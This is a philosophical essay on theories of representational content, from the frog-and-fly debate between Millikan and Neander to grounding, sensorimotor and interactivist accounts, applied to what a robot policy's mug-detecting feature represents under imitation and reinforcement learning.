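The frog will snap at a fly, but also at a dark pellet tossed past it. The signal that makes it snap might mean "frog food" or "small moving object", and theories of content differ on whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake.

For Ruth Millikan, a signal's content depends on what uses it. She describes a representation as passing from a producer (the frog's visual system) to a consumer (the mechanism that fires the tongue), which selection or learning has fitted to work together. The content is whatever the signal had to correspond to when, in the past, the consumer did its job in the way that led to its spread. The tongue's job is to feed the frog, and it did so when there was food where the signal placed it, so the content is "frog food here now". Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in the same way. The monkeys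 run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third, and each call is true when that response would help them survive.

Neander starts from the producer instead. On her account a visual system has a response function: selection favoured it for going into a certain state when something in the world caused it to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her analysis, a state R of a sensory system has the content "C is present" if

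1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C, and
2. where selection also favoured producing R in response to something nearer, such as light on the retina, it did so because that was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

A frog's eye responds to a thing in the same way whether or not the thing is nutritious. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity to nutritiousness, because frogs never had one, so Neander takes the content of the frog's visual state to be roughly "something small, dark and moving here".

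| What sets off the signal | Millikan: "frog food" | Neander: "small, dark, moving" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct |
| A dark pellet flying past | error | correct |
| An experimenter's hand, in a frog with a damaged thalamus | error | error |

The example of the hand is real. Frogs with that kind of brain damage try to catch all sorts of unsuitable things, including their own limbs.

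Each answer has a drawback. A frog also needs oxygen and gravity to benefit from a catch, and it does badly if the fly carries a disease or a crow is standing nearby. Critics have asked why Millikan's content doesn't include these conditions. Her defenders can exclude oxygen and gravity because both are present whether or not the signal is. Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about the crow, so the visual system's function cannot be to produce signals that match crow-free food. This is a good reply, but it brings her closer to Neander, because what the producer can detect now limits the content.

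Paul Pietroski raised a related objection with an invented creature, the kimu. Kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an internal state that red things cause. The kimu with this state enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here", even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She thinks a state can represent one property and be caused by another, because otherwise no animal could represent food as food.

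Neander's account would handle the kimu more naturally, since she can give their state the content "red". But it covers less, because Neander restricts it to low-level cognition without concepts, as Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. Even there, the word "cause" in her formula makes a large difference to which content a state gets. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, compares the formula with a version on which a state has the function of varying together with something, whether or not that thing causes it, and the two assign different contents. Depth vision is an awkward case for Neander because, as one critic argues, some cues to distance vary with distance without being caused by it.

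In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte (2012) proposed replacing intuitions about frogs with an empirical test of the contents each theory assigns. He and Neander have both argued that Millikan's contents fit badly with vision science, according to which an animal's brain works out surface features first and anything deeper afterwards. There is still no agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, current theories have ample resources to settle what the frog represents, but *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the proposed solutions is convincing.

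For a robot, both answers could be useful. If a mug feature fires at a red bowl, an engineer repairing the camera system wants to know whether the policy's vision responded as it normally does to red, round things. An engineer responsible for the mugs wants to know that the arm has picked up the wrong object. Millikan also allows for signals that both describe a situation and call for a response. If the mug feature is one of these, "mug here" and "close the gripper now" might both be correct labels.

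### Shea's conditions

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) suits trained networks better than the older theories because it doesn't require a clean division between producer and consumer. Most layers of a transformer consume the output of earlier layers and produce input for later ones, so most states are on both sides of that division.

Shea requires the system to have a task function, an outcome that it produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. Robustly means in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this condition, and one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. The stabilising process can be natural selection, individual learning or a past contribution to the system's own survival. Shea also accepts functions that come from design.

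Next, some internal component must stand in an exploitable relation to the world. One such relation is correlation, as when a single feature is usually active when the mug is near. Another is structural correspondence, which requires a set of internal states. The relations among these states mirror relations among things outside, such as the layout of a table, just as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

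Finally, that relation has to help explain how the system achieves the outcome. A feature that correlates with the colour of the tablecloth meets the previous condition but not this one if the colour never affects the task.

### A policy that learned by imitation

In imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of what a demonstrator saw and did, and train the network to output the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's camera images. If o is an observation, a the action recorded with it and π_θ(o) the action of a network with weights θ, training reduces the average mismatch

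L(θ) = mean of ‖π_θ(o) − a‖²

or some similar measure. Gradient descent does this in small steps, θ ← θ − η∇L, where ∇L contains, for each weight, how much the mismatch would grow if that weight increased slightly, and η sets the size of the step. These steps are the selecting. Weights change in whatever direction brings the output closer to the recorded action, and the features that the weights produce change with them.

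In training by gradient descent, success means matching the demonstrator's actions. The arm need not move during training, and no term in the loss L measures whether a mug left the table. The most literal task function is therefore "do what the demonstrator did", and the mug feature's most literal content would be something like "this is where the demonstrator closes the gripper". Philosophers who study language models have a similar worry that the models' states might be about words and never about the things words refer to.

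One can resist this by pointing out that the demonstrator closed the gripper there to pick up a mug. If the mug had been somewhere else, she would have reached somewhere else, so the mug helps explain why the policy's output matches her action. On this longer explanation, the feature helps the policy match her because it correlates with the mug, and "mug" is a reasonable content. Shea's allowance for design functions supports the same conclusion, because the engineers built the policy to move mugs and chose their recordings accordingly. But on both arguments, the content comes partly from the purposes of the demonstrator or the engineers, rather than from gradient descent alone.

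The recordings can weaken this link. Some of π0.7's came from failed runs, in which the recorded action didn't pick up the mug.

In π0.7, the action expert is the obvious candidate for the consumer of features in the backbone. In OpenVLA, the later layers are. The backbone's pretraining complicates its selection history. Biologists have a similar problem with the wings of emus, which descend from wings that selection favoured for flight. Some philosophers say that only recent selection counts, including the kind that preserves a trait by weeding out harmful changes. By that standard, a value vector whose theme survives from pretraining keeps its function only if it was useful during robot training. Otherwise, its list of words describes a function it has lost, as the emu's wing has lost the function of flight.

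That leaves the choice between mug and spot, and a small calculation shows how little gradient descent can do about it. Suppose a policy has two internal signals. One, m, is 1 when the gripper is at the mug and 0 otherwise, and the other, s, is 1 when the gripper is at the usual spot. Its closing command is w₁m + w₂s. In the recordings the mug never moves, so m and s are always equal, and the demonstrator closes the gripper (a = 1) exactly when both are 1. If this happens in a proportion p of the frames, then

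∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂w₂ = 2p(w₁ + w₂ − 1)

Both weights always change by the same amount, and they stop changing when they add up to 1. If they start at 0.3 and 0, they end at 0.65 and 0.35. Now move the mug. The closing command is 0.65 at the mug and 0.35 at the empty spot, so a gripper that closes above 0.5 goes for the mug. If the starting weights were the other way round, it would close on empty air. What the trained policy does in the new scene depends entirely on its random start. (Real networks don't start with two such tidy signals, and training may favour whichever cue is easier to extract.)

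Jerry Fodor raised this objection to teleosemantics using the frog. If all the flies in a pond are small, dark, moving things and vice versa, a mechanism that catches one also catches the other, and we cannot tell them apart by appealing to selection. Millikan can answer that a mug at the spot explains why past grasps lifted something, while the spot alone does not. She would probably call the grasp that closes on empty air an error about a mug. Neander would have to find out what the network is sensitive to. Here m and s are separate vehicles, so they can have different contents. If a single feature responds only to the edge of the table at that point, training cannot have favoured it for responding to mugs. So on Neander's theory, experiments that move the mug bear directly on content, while Millikan could accept the same result and still say that the feature is about mugs and often wrong.

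A fault that was present throughout training causes a different problem. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have trouble allowing for a creature that gets something wrong in the same way every time. Colour vision might be an example, if objects have no colours. Similarly, a policy's camera might always have pointed slightly to the left, so that training taught the policy's later layers to correct for it. An engineer might say that the early layers misplace every mug. On Millikan's theory, the early layers place every mug correctly, because the later layers succeed by treating the signal as the true position.

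### When training rewards outcomes

In reinforcement learning the policy acts, and a reward signal scores the result. A simple version changes the weights after each run by

Δθ = ηR ∇ log π_θ(a | o)

summed over the run's steps, where π_θ(a | o) is now the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. If R is 1 when the mug has left the table and 0 otherwise, the actions in successful runs become more likely and failed runs change nothing. No demonstrator's action appears in the formula. The outcome that training stabilises is a lifted mug, so "mug within reach" follows from Shea's conditions without a detour through anyone's reasons for reaching. It is also much closer to Dretske's conditioning, in which a state gains control of a movement because the movement paid off.

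If the mug always stays in one place, rewards alone don't distinguish the mug from its spot. But a policy that acts for itself makes mistakes, and some of them reveal the difference. When the arm knocks the mug aside and then closes on the empty spot, m is 0, s is 1 and the reward is 0. A policy that relies on m will collect more reward in such runs than one that relies on s. The earlier recordings don't include these mistakes because the demonstrator was too competent to make them.

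Rewards also make content harder to identify. Strictly, training stabilises a high reward, and a camera or a line of simulator code determines when that reward is given. If the code checks only whether some object is above a certain height, a feature that helps the arm raise any object will earn as much reward as one specific to mugs. There is then as much reason to take the content to be "something liftable" as "mug".

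### Training as natural selection

Several writers extend this view from frogs to networks. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper that disagrees with them, the influential approach is to treat training as the process that gives internal states their functions. If training favoured a state because it carried information about something outside the model, then the state's function is to represent that thing. The paper mentions Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023) and *The Vector Grounding Problem* by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who ask what could connect a vector inside a network to the world rather than only to other vectors.

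Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare the training of language models to natural selection. Toads have certain internal states because ancestors with those states caught more flies, and a model has certain weights because those weights lowered its loss. A weight's function is the part it played in lowering the loss. They also note that the two processes differ, since mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss.

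Training also differs from natural selection in that it usually involves one network and no population of rivals. If selection requires variants that compete and reproduce, gradient descent isn't selection. But many teleosemanticists have given up that requirement. Conditioning doesn't breed rival animals either, and the philosopher Justin Garson argues that it is enough for a process to retain some things and not others, as when a brain keeps some of its connections. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more general point that a theory tied to evolutionary history alone will struggle with artificial systems. Most of these views still require some kind of history, so they imply that an accidental duplicate of a trained network would have no content, or, as Shea says of an accidental duplicate of a human, no settled content at first.

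Cappelen and Dever explain reference differently in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They start from Saul Kripke's account of names, on which a name refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of uses leading to the current one, and remove the parts that apply only to human beings. A network's states could then get their reference from the people whose words it learned from. This idea is attractive for VLAs, because their backbones learned from text by people who had handled mugs. It would apply more easily to a feature that the word "mug" activates than to one that only input from the wrist camera activates. Cappelen and Dever do use teleosemantics, but to explain predication, which is attributing a property to something, as in "the mug is red".

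### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions* starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. A system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company uses a chatbot to answer questions, then answering questions is its function, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word.

The philosopher Hurshman objected in 2024 that nobody has intentions about the inside of a neural network, so its components have no functions that derive from intentions. The conference paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals contribute to that by forming plates, so forming plates is their function. By the same reasoning,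 a feature's function is whatever it does that helps the whole system do what people use it for.

Like functions from training, these functions allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. The argument for preferring them is that they suit the purposes of people who study networks, who want to predict failures and make models work better at their present tasks. The paper argues that a feature's history is mostly irrelevant to those goals.

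The two accounts differ on a kind of failure that actually occurs. Suppose the policy reaches for the old spot in a new kitchen, and its feature is active there. If the function comes from imitation, and imitation favoured "reach here", the feature has made no mistake. If the function comes from the owner, who wants the mugs cleared, the feature has misrepresented, and most people would want the fault described this way in a repair report.

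It is more doubtful that history is irrelevant. An engineer who knows that policies tend to fall back on trained habits can predict from the training data that the robot will reach for the old spot, and knowing what the owner wants would not help her. Content that depends on the owner's wishes is also unstable. A film crew might hire the same robot because it closes its gripper on empty air, and the same activation in the same feature would then be functioning correctly. Baker and colleagues accept that content depends on an interpreter in this way, but someone who hopes to find out what the robot itself takes to be on the table will not accept this.

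Explaining a robot's functions by its designers' intentions is compatible with explaining them by selection history. Millikan (1989) distinguishes two ways an item can have a proper function. It can exist because earlier items of its type did something, or it can be the product of a device that has a function and normally performs it by producing such items. An engineer's intentions could be such a device, since they have functions on Millikan's theory, and the robot would get its function from them. The content of the robot's states would then depend on human minds. That would be circular in a theory of where all content comes from, but it may be acceptable in a theory about robots.

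### Coordination with the surroundings

Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, keeps the idea that a state's content is the information it has the function of carrying, but drops selection as the source of functions. On his account, a part of an organism has a function if it stably contributes to the organism's goals of survival, development, reproduction and helping others. One of his objections to theories like Dretske's is that they fix a state's function only after a learning period ends, but brains never stop learning.

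He describes a nervous system as building a simulation of its body and environment and using it to issue movement commands. The system then corrects the simulation with what the senses report, taking its own commands into account. This gives him an answer to the problem that Dretske's bacteria raised. As an animal moves around a flower, the pattern of light on its retina keeps changing while the flower stays where it is. A system that has to predict what it will see next does best by tracking the flower. A policy gets the same kind of evidence from a wrist camera closing in on a mug, if anything in the policy learns from it.

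For Piccinini, a system makes an error when it uses a representation that predicts less well than another one it has. An animal might take a horse for a cow on a dark night, for example. Its cow representation leads it to expect a moo and an increasingly cow-like shape, and when these don't come, a properly working system switches to its horse representation. This standard doesn't depend on the system's history, and researchers could apply it to any network that makes predictions. Oddly, though, it implies that an animal with no horse representation, for which "cow" is the best predictor available, makes no mistake when it takes the horse for a cow. Likewise, a policy that has learned about mugs but never about bowls would make no mistake in taking a bowl for a mug.

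Piccinini accepts "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" as descriptions of what the frog's state represents, as long as they pick out the same things where the frog lives. He admits that they don't quite, since frogs eat more than flies. By that reasoning, there may be no fact about whether the robot's feature means "mug" or "spot" while the robot stays in the room where the two coincide. Frogs rarely leave their ponds, but companies sell robots for use in other people's kitchens, where the two may no longer coincide.

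He also has an answer to a problem that *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) finds in standard teleosemantics. Selection can favour a state for the way later stages use it only if those stages already use it in some organised way. The theory therefore explains which content a state has but assumes that the state already belongs to a working system. A network with random weights, for example, is not yet such a system, because its later layers do nothing useful with the states they receive. Piccinini holds that learning builds the states and the operations on them together, each making the other useful. This seems right for gradient descent, which adjusts all the layers it reaches at every step.

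But Piccinini thinks that original content, the kind that doesn't depend on someone else's, takes more than joint construction. The system has to learn from the effects of its own movements on its body and surroundings, and it needs internal signals that evaluate how things are going for it. He wrote in 2022 that typical artificial networks don't act through a body in real time, but π0.7 does. Its robots don't have to survive or reproduce, although Piccinini allows that an artefact can have functions by contributing to the goals of the organisms that use it. The learning condition is harder for an imitation policy to meet. When the gripper misses, the next camera image shows the mug still on the table, and the policy may try again, but the miss doesn't change its weights.

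## The view that content is acquired by moving and sensing

If a robot's states get their functions from a demonstrator, an engineer or an owner, their content may not be the robot's own. According to some views in philosophy, psychology and robotics, a robot can have content of its own, but only by interacting with its surroundings. On these views, a state is about a mug because of what the agent can do with the mug and how doing so would change its sensations.

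### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) described the worry behind these views. He was criticising the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. An observer may interpret such a system as thinking about horses, but a reader can also interpret the marks in a book, and those marks mean nothing to the book. Harnad calls such interpretations parasitic on the meanings in our heads.

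He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts sometimes do, by comparing the symbols with that language and with what they know of the world. A person with no first language would go endlessly from one string of meaningless marks to the next.

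The standard reply was that symbols acquire meaning once the system has the right connection to the world, perhaps through a camera. Harnad thought this left nearly the whole problem unsolved, since the hard part is picking out the horses from everything a camera might show. In his solution, "iconic" representations are analogue copies of what reaches the senses, and are enough to tell whether two views differ. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that separate members of a category from things that might be confused with them, and a neural network could learn these features. The word "horse" names a categorical representation. Further symbols combine grounded ones in the form "an X is a Y that is Z", so someone who has grounded "mug" and "lid" can understand "travel mug" before seeing one.

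A VLA looks well grounded by this standard, because it receives images as well as words and can learn in training which features matter for grasping. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed a stricter test in 2005, the zero semantical commitment condition. A solution must not build meanings into the agent at the start or import them later from someone who already has them. The agent may use only its own capacities, such as sensing, moving and computing. They judged that Harnad's solution failed, because a network that learns categories from labelled examples takes them from whoever wrote the labels. A VLA fails more thoroughly, since people wrote the text that its backbone learned from and demonstrators chose the movements it was trained on.

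It would be absurd to require that an agent learn the meaning of every word by moving and sensing, because children learn most of their words from people who already know them. The requirement makes more sense for an agent's first meanings, since it has no earlier ones to build on.

### Sensorimotor contingencies

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë suggested in 2001 that perceiving is a skill. A perceiver has a practical grasp of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensations change as one moves. When someone looks straight at a horizontal line, it projects onto the retina as a straight line. If the eye turns to a point above or below the line, the projection bends into an arc, and if the eye moves along the line, the projection doesn't change. For O'Regan and Noë, seeing that the line is straight involves knowing how to explore it according to such rules. Hearing differs from seeing because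 its rules are different. For example, turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other.

*Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2023), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which participants wore a virtual-reality headset whose display flashed whenever they looked towards an invisible object. By moving their heads, they could make out the object's rough outline. No single flash has a shape, so they could only have got the outline from the relation between where they looked and when the display flashed.

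O'Regan and Noë say little about what it means to master a contingency. They describe a working missile guidance system as tuned to the contingencies of tracking aeroplanes, and a broken one as having a kind of "ineffectual mastery" of them, which is a puzzling notion. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, trace some of the confusion to the word "contingency", which they split into four notions. They treat the agent and its surroundings as one system of changing quantities. The environment affects the sensors (s), the sensors affect the agent's internal state (a), the internal state sets the motor commands (m), and the resulting movement changes how the environment affects the sensors. Their main example is judging the softness of a sponge by squeezing it.

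| Notion | Meaning | With the sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | How sensation depends on any movement the body could make | Pressure rises as the fingers close, and vanishes if they open wider than the sponge |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The paths that this agent follows, given its internal state | The fingers squeeze until they meet a certain resistance, relax, and squeeze again |
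| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern in those paths that helps with a task | How far the fingers travel before turning back separates soft sponges from hard ones |
| Sensorimotor strategy | An organisation of such patterns that the agent prefers by some standard | Someone with thousands of sponges to sort squeezes each one only once |

A broken missile may still follow stable paths, so it has a habitat, but none of those paths helps it track anything. It has no coordination in this sense, and we need not credit it with a useless kind of mastery.

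Mathematically, the sensorimotor environment corresponds to ∂s/∂m, the change in sensation when the command varies freely and everything else stays fixed. The habitat corresponds to ds/dm along the paths the agent takes, where its internal state determines the command. Researchers who record a trained policy's rollouts observe only its habitat. To measure the sensorimotor environment, they would have to control the arm with commands that don't depend on what its cameras show.

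Agents with similar sensors and movements may also rely on different contingencies. Pak reports that humans, macaques and lemurs separate objects from their backgrounds by how surfaces shift against one another at an edge, while treeshrews and rats rely on texture.

### Patterns that the agent makes by moving

Buhrmann and colleagues built a simulation to show what the loop between sensing and acting contributes. An agent moves back and forth past a bump, and a single sensor measures how near the surface is. A small neural network controls the agent's velocity, and its only input is the rate at which that measurement changes. The agent has to stay near the peak of a narrow bump and move away from a wide one. The bumps vary in height and position, so no single reading distinguishes narrow from wide. An evolutionary algorithm found network settings that solve the task.

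The best agent approaches both kinds of bump in the same way. At a narrow one it swings back and forth, gradually moving up to the peak, but at a wide one it leaves. If its input were held fixed, the network would settle at one of two velocities, about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other. At a narrow bump it never settles, because each movement changes the input and sends the network towards the other velocity before it has reached the first. This stable swinging is a property of the agent and the bump together. A researcher who looked for a "narrow bump" feature in the network at a single instant might well miss it, since the difference lies in how activity changes over several swings.

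Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier made a similar point in the late 1990s with robots that distinguish large cylinders from small ones. What a robot's sensors register when it meets a cylinder depends on its distance and angle as well as on the cylinder's size. But if the robot circles the cylinder while keeping the reading of one proximity sensor nearly constant, the relation between its wheel speeds reveals the size. If the robot's centre is a distance r from the cylinder's axis and its wheels are a distance w apart, then

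outer wheel speed / inner wheel speed = (r + w/2) / (r − w/2)

Suppose, as an invented example, the wheels are 5 cm apart and the robot keeps its centre 4 cm from the surface. For a cylinder with a radius of 2 cm, r is 6 cm and the ratio is 8.5/3.5, or about 2.4. For a radius of 6 cm, r is 10 cm and the ratio is 12.5/7.5, or about 1.7. The ratio stays the same all the way round each cylinder. The robot produces this constant signal, or invariance, by moving, so a robot that stood still would not have it to learn from.

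The question of function remains in both examples. A pattern counts as a coordination only if it serves a task, and Buhrmann and colleagues deliberately leave open whether tasks and standards come from evolution, from goal-seeking mechanisms or from an organism's efforts to keep itself alive. In their simulation, they set the task themselves by choosing what the evolutionary algorithm rewarded.

### An agent that has access only to its own states

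Choe, Yang and Eng (2007), in *Autonomous Learning of the Semantics of Internal Sensory States*, built an agent that comes closer to satisfying Taddeo and Floridi. They start from the observation that a scientist who records from a neuron can work out what its activity stands for by comparing it with the picture in front of the animal, but the next neuron has no access to that picture. If it also has no information about how earlier stages produced the activity, it seems to have no way to determine what the activity is about.

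The agent looks at a 31-by-31-pixel patch of a larger image. A bank of n filters, each tuned to edges at a particular angle, turns the patch into a vector of responses r, scaled to unit length. The index of the most active filter is the agent's sensory state s. The learning procedure has access to r and s, but not to the image or any description of the filters. It can shift the agent's gaze by 7 pixels in any of 2n directions, two for each filter because the gaze can move either way along an edge.

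Suppose the gaze rests on an edge that rises to the right at 45 degrees. Moving the gaze along the edge keeps the same filter the most active, while moving it across the edge takes the edge out of view and changes the state. The movements that leave the state unchanged therefore have the same slant as the edge. An agent that learns which movements those are has learned something about the outside world from its own states and commands alone.

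The agent learns from a reward that measures how little its responses change from one step to the next:

ρₜ₊₁ = rₜ · rₜ₊₁

This is 1 if the two lists of responses are identical and −1 if they are exact opposites. The agent keeps a table R(s, a) with a row for each state and a column for each movement, and after every step it adjusts one entry:

R(sₜ, aₜ) ← R(sₜ, aₜ) + αρₜ₊₁, with α = 0.002

It then divides each entry in the row by the row's total, so that the row adds up to 1 again. Movements with higher entries become more likely. On 30 per cent of steps the agent repeats its last movement, which helps early in training. It has to move at every step, because otherwise it could earn a perfect reward by staying still.

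In an example with four filters and eight movements, every entry in the row for 45 degrees starts at 0.125. The agent moves up and to the right along the edge and gets a reward of 0.9, which raises the entry for that movement to 0.1268. The row now adds up to 1.0018, and dividing by that sum makes the entry about 0.1266 and the other seven about 0.1248. A single step changes very little, but over thousands of steps the entries for the two movements along the edge should become larger than the rest. In the ideal table, those two entries are 0.5 each and the others in the row are zero.

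Choe and colleagues first trained the agent for 200,000 steps on a drawing of intersecting straight lines. The average reward levelled off after about 10,000 steps, but the difference between the learned table and the ideal one kept shrinking until about step 180,000. The agent's gaze moved almost at random before training and made long, straight sweeps along the lines afterwards.

They then used four photographs, of flowers, ducks and two plants, with eight filters and sixteen movements. The tables were again close to the ideal, with some errors, such as in the row for 112 degrees when the agent trained on the ducks. Rewards were lower than with the drawing because edges in photographs are short and curved, so the gaze soon runs off them. Finally, they ran the procedure in an office, using a real webcam that could turn and tilt, with a house plant in front of it. The same pattern emerged,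 although only the camera moved.

Nobody gave the agent a label such as "diagonal", and it could compute the reward from its own states. But its designers chose filters and movements that match each other, which guaranteed that there was a correspondence to find. A critic can also object, repeating Harnad's complaint, that "moving diagonally" is the designers' description. The agent contains only numbered states and commands, and it takes an outside observer to notice that the movement and the edge have the same slant.

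Choe and colleagues reply that the agent needs no knowledge about its actions, because it only has to be able to perform them. They count the action itself as the state's content. They are right that the match between state and edge depends on what the agent does, whatever the numbers in its table. If someone swapped the motor cables before training, so that each command moved the gaze in a different direction, the agent would fill in a different table but still end up sweeping along diagonal edges. However, the reply proves less than the word "semantics" in their title suggests. The state guides the agent along diagonal edges, but the agent may not take any edge to be diagonal.

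The method could in principle help with the mug. If the robot pushes the mug a little way and follows it with the gripper, a state that stands for the mug should persist, but one that stands for the spot on the table should not. The robot could run this test on itself without labels. In practice, most of the camera image would change during the push, so the robot would have to look for constancy in only part of its activations. Choe and colleagues suggest such an extension and say it may need some mechanism of attention.

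### Inferring the dimensions of space

That agent's movements were already laid out in a plane. Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, asked whether an agent could discover the space it lives in without knowing what its sensors measure or what its commands do. Their argument depends on compensation. When an object moves a metre away, its image shrinks, and an agent that walks a metre after it gets the old image back. Changing colour is different, since no amount of walking will undo it. An agent can count the kinds of change that it is able to undo in this way:

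d = p + e − b

The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a later implementation, explains the terms. The agent first discards sensations that never respond to the environment, such as the felt position of its own joints. For the remaining sensations, p is the number of independent ways they vary when only the body moves, e is the number when only the environment changes, and b is the number when both do. Changes that the body and the environment can each produce are counted twice in p + e but only once in b, so the difference, d = p + e − b, is the number of kinds of change that the agent can compensate for.

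For example, an agent might slide along a rail with two lamps on it, with two of its sensors measuring the distances to the lamps. When only the agent moves, both distances change together, so p = 1. When only the lamps move, the distances change independently, so e = 2. When everything moves, there are still two distances, so b = 2 and d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. This is correct because there is only one way to shift along a rail.

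If the agent also has a third sensor, for brightness, and a pupil that it can open and close, its body can produce one more kind of change, so p = 2. The lamps don't vary in brightness, so e is still 2, but b rises to 3, and d = 2 + 2 − 3 is still 1. The method correctly treats the pupil as part of the body and not as a dimension of space. But if the lamps can also grow dimmer together, e becomes 3 and d becomes 2, although the rail hasn't changed. The agent can compensate for dimmer lamps by opening its pupil, and the count alone doesn't distinguish this from moving.

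Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, tried a more elaborate version on a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. They mixed its 90 sensory signals at random into 300 inputs, and let it move by means of 300 outputs, also randomly mixed, so that no single input or output had an obvious meaning. Underneath were 16 controls: six for the position and orientation of the head, and five for each eye. The algorithm found 14 independent ways for the body to change sensations. This was right, because a rat's pupil and eyelids both just alter the total light entering the eye, which removes one control per eye. Nine light sources moving in three dimensions gave 27 for the environment. Together, body and environment gave 35, so

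d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6

A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in six independent ways, by shifting in three directions and turning about three axes. The algorithm also found the motor commands that produce such movements. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas the earlier random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

Philipona and colleagues prove that only one aspect of the relation between movement and sensation does not depend on how the sensors encode it. That aspect is which changes leave all sensations the same. For example, a light sensor of unknown design near a single small lamp could give readings in any units and on any scale, but they will be equal at equal distances from the lamp. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts divide the same activations along different directions. If content depended on compensation,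 these differences would not matter, because every division that kept all the information would yield the same compensations.

The simulation required the lights to stay still while the rat moved. An agent in an ordinary room can't arrange that or easily tell whether it has happened. The algorithm also could not yet separate shifts from turns. Finding objects was a goal for future work, so the rat had acquired something like a sense of space but no internal state about an object such as a lamp.

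### Errors the agent can detect for itself

Mark Bickhard, an American philosopher and psychologist, has spent decades developing a theory of content called interactivism. He objects that most theories let an observer say that an agent is wrong but give the agent no way of finding out. On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong because of what fed its ancestors, which the frog cannot find out. The frog also cannot compare its internal state with the world, because it has access to the world only through such states.

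Bickhard proposes instead that a state represents by indicating which interactions are possible. The mug feature might indicate that if the robot's gripper closes now, the finger sensors will register resistance. The indicated outcome has to be an internal state of the robot, such as a signal from those sensors. If it were "a mug in the gripper", the robot would already need to be able to represent mugs, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

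An indication like this is right only in certain conditions, such as when something solid is between the fingers. Those conditions are the state's implicit content. If the gripper closes on air, the expected signal doesn't come, and the robot can detect the failure on its own.

This view assigns errors differently from theories that appeal to selection. It rightly counts a grasp at the mug's old spot as an error by the robot's own standard, but it does not count a grasp at a red bowl as one if the bowl resists the fingers as a mug would. To have a state about mugs specifically, the robot would need expectations that a bowl would not meet, perhaps about where the handle is or how the object tips when it pours. Bickhard similarly describes a child's idea of a toy block as a web of possible interactions (looking at it, turning it over, chewing it) that remains available after the child puts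 the block away but not after someone burns it. For the child, an object is roughly whatever keeps such a web of interactions available.

The frog, then, has made an error if the pellet fails to produce whatever internal state normally follows a catch. If the pellet goes down exactly like a fly, the frog cannot discover that anything was wrong. An interactivist could say that the error shows up later, when the frog is still hungry, but by then the error will be hard to trace to one snap of the tongue.

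A policy that reacts to each new camera image doesn't automatically meet Bickhard's condition. If it tries again after a miss, it may be reacting to the mug as it did the first time, without registering that an expectation failed. The generated pictures in π0.7's prompt come close to an expected outcome, but they serve as instructions. Researchers could test for expectations by looking for a state that predicts resistance before the gripper closes, then checking whether a mismatch between predicted and actual resistance changes what the policy does next.

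Bickhard also has to explain why some outcomes are failures and not just surprises. He bases his explanation on self-maintenance. Living things stop existing unless they keep acting in suitable ways, so some outcomes are bad for them. A robot arm on a table doesn't keep itself in existence. Pak describes a simulation by Egbert and Barandiaran that gives an artificial agent something similar. The agent tries only to repeat the paths it has taken before. It learned to bounce a ball against a wall, which made a repeatable pattern possible, and to avoid a diamond shape that rarely came back. The agent acquired a preference that nobody had specified as a task, though its designers had decided that it should seek repetition.

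### Red, seven and the mug in the next room

These theories work best for the shapes and positions of solid things nearby, and critics ask how they could cover the other things minds and machines appear to represent. Colour is a problem because an eye movement can be diagonal, like an edge, but it can't be red. Choe and colleagues admit that their method doesn't work for colour and works poorly for smell, since actions such as sniffing are related to an odour's strength but don't distinguish one odour from another. They mention Edmund Rolls's proposal that such states get their meaning from reward instead, which might work for the smell of food but seems less promising for the colour of a red mug.

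O'Regan and Noë explain colour better, because a sensorimotor contingency (a rule for how sensation changes with movement) need not resemble the property it reveals. The light reflected by a red surface changes in a characteristic way as the surface, the lamp or the observer moves. Choe and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing the rule linking movement to colour changed how people experienced colours. It is uncertain whether a robot that works under fixed lighting, and was trained on data in which every red thing is a mug, would encounter enough variation in reflected light to separate the colour from the object.

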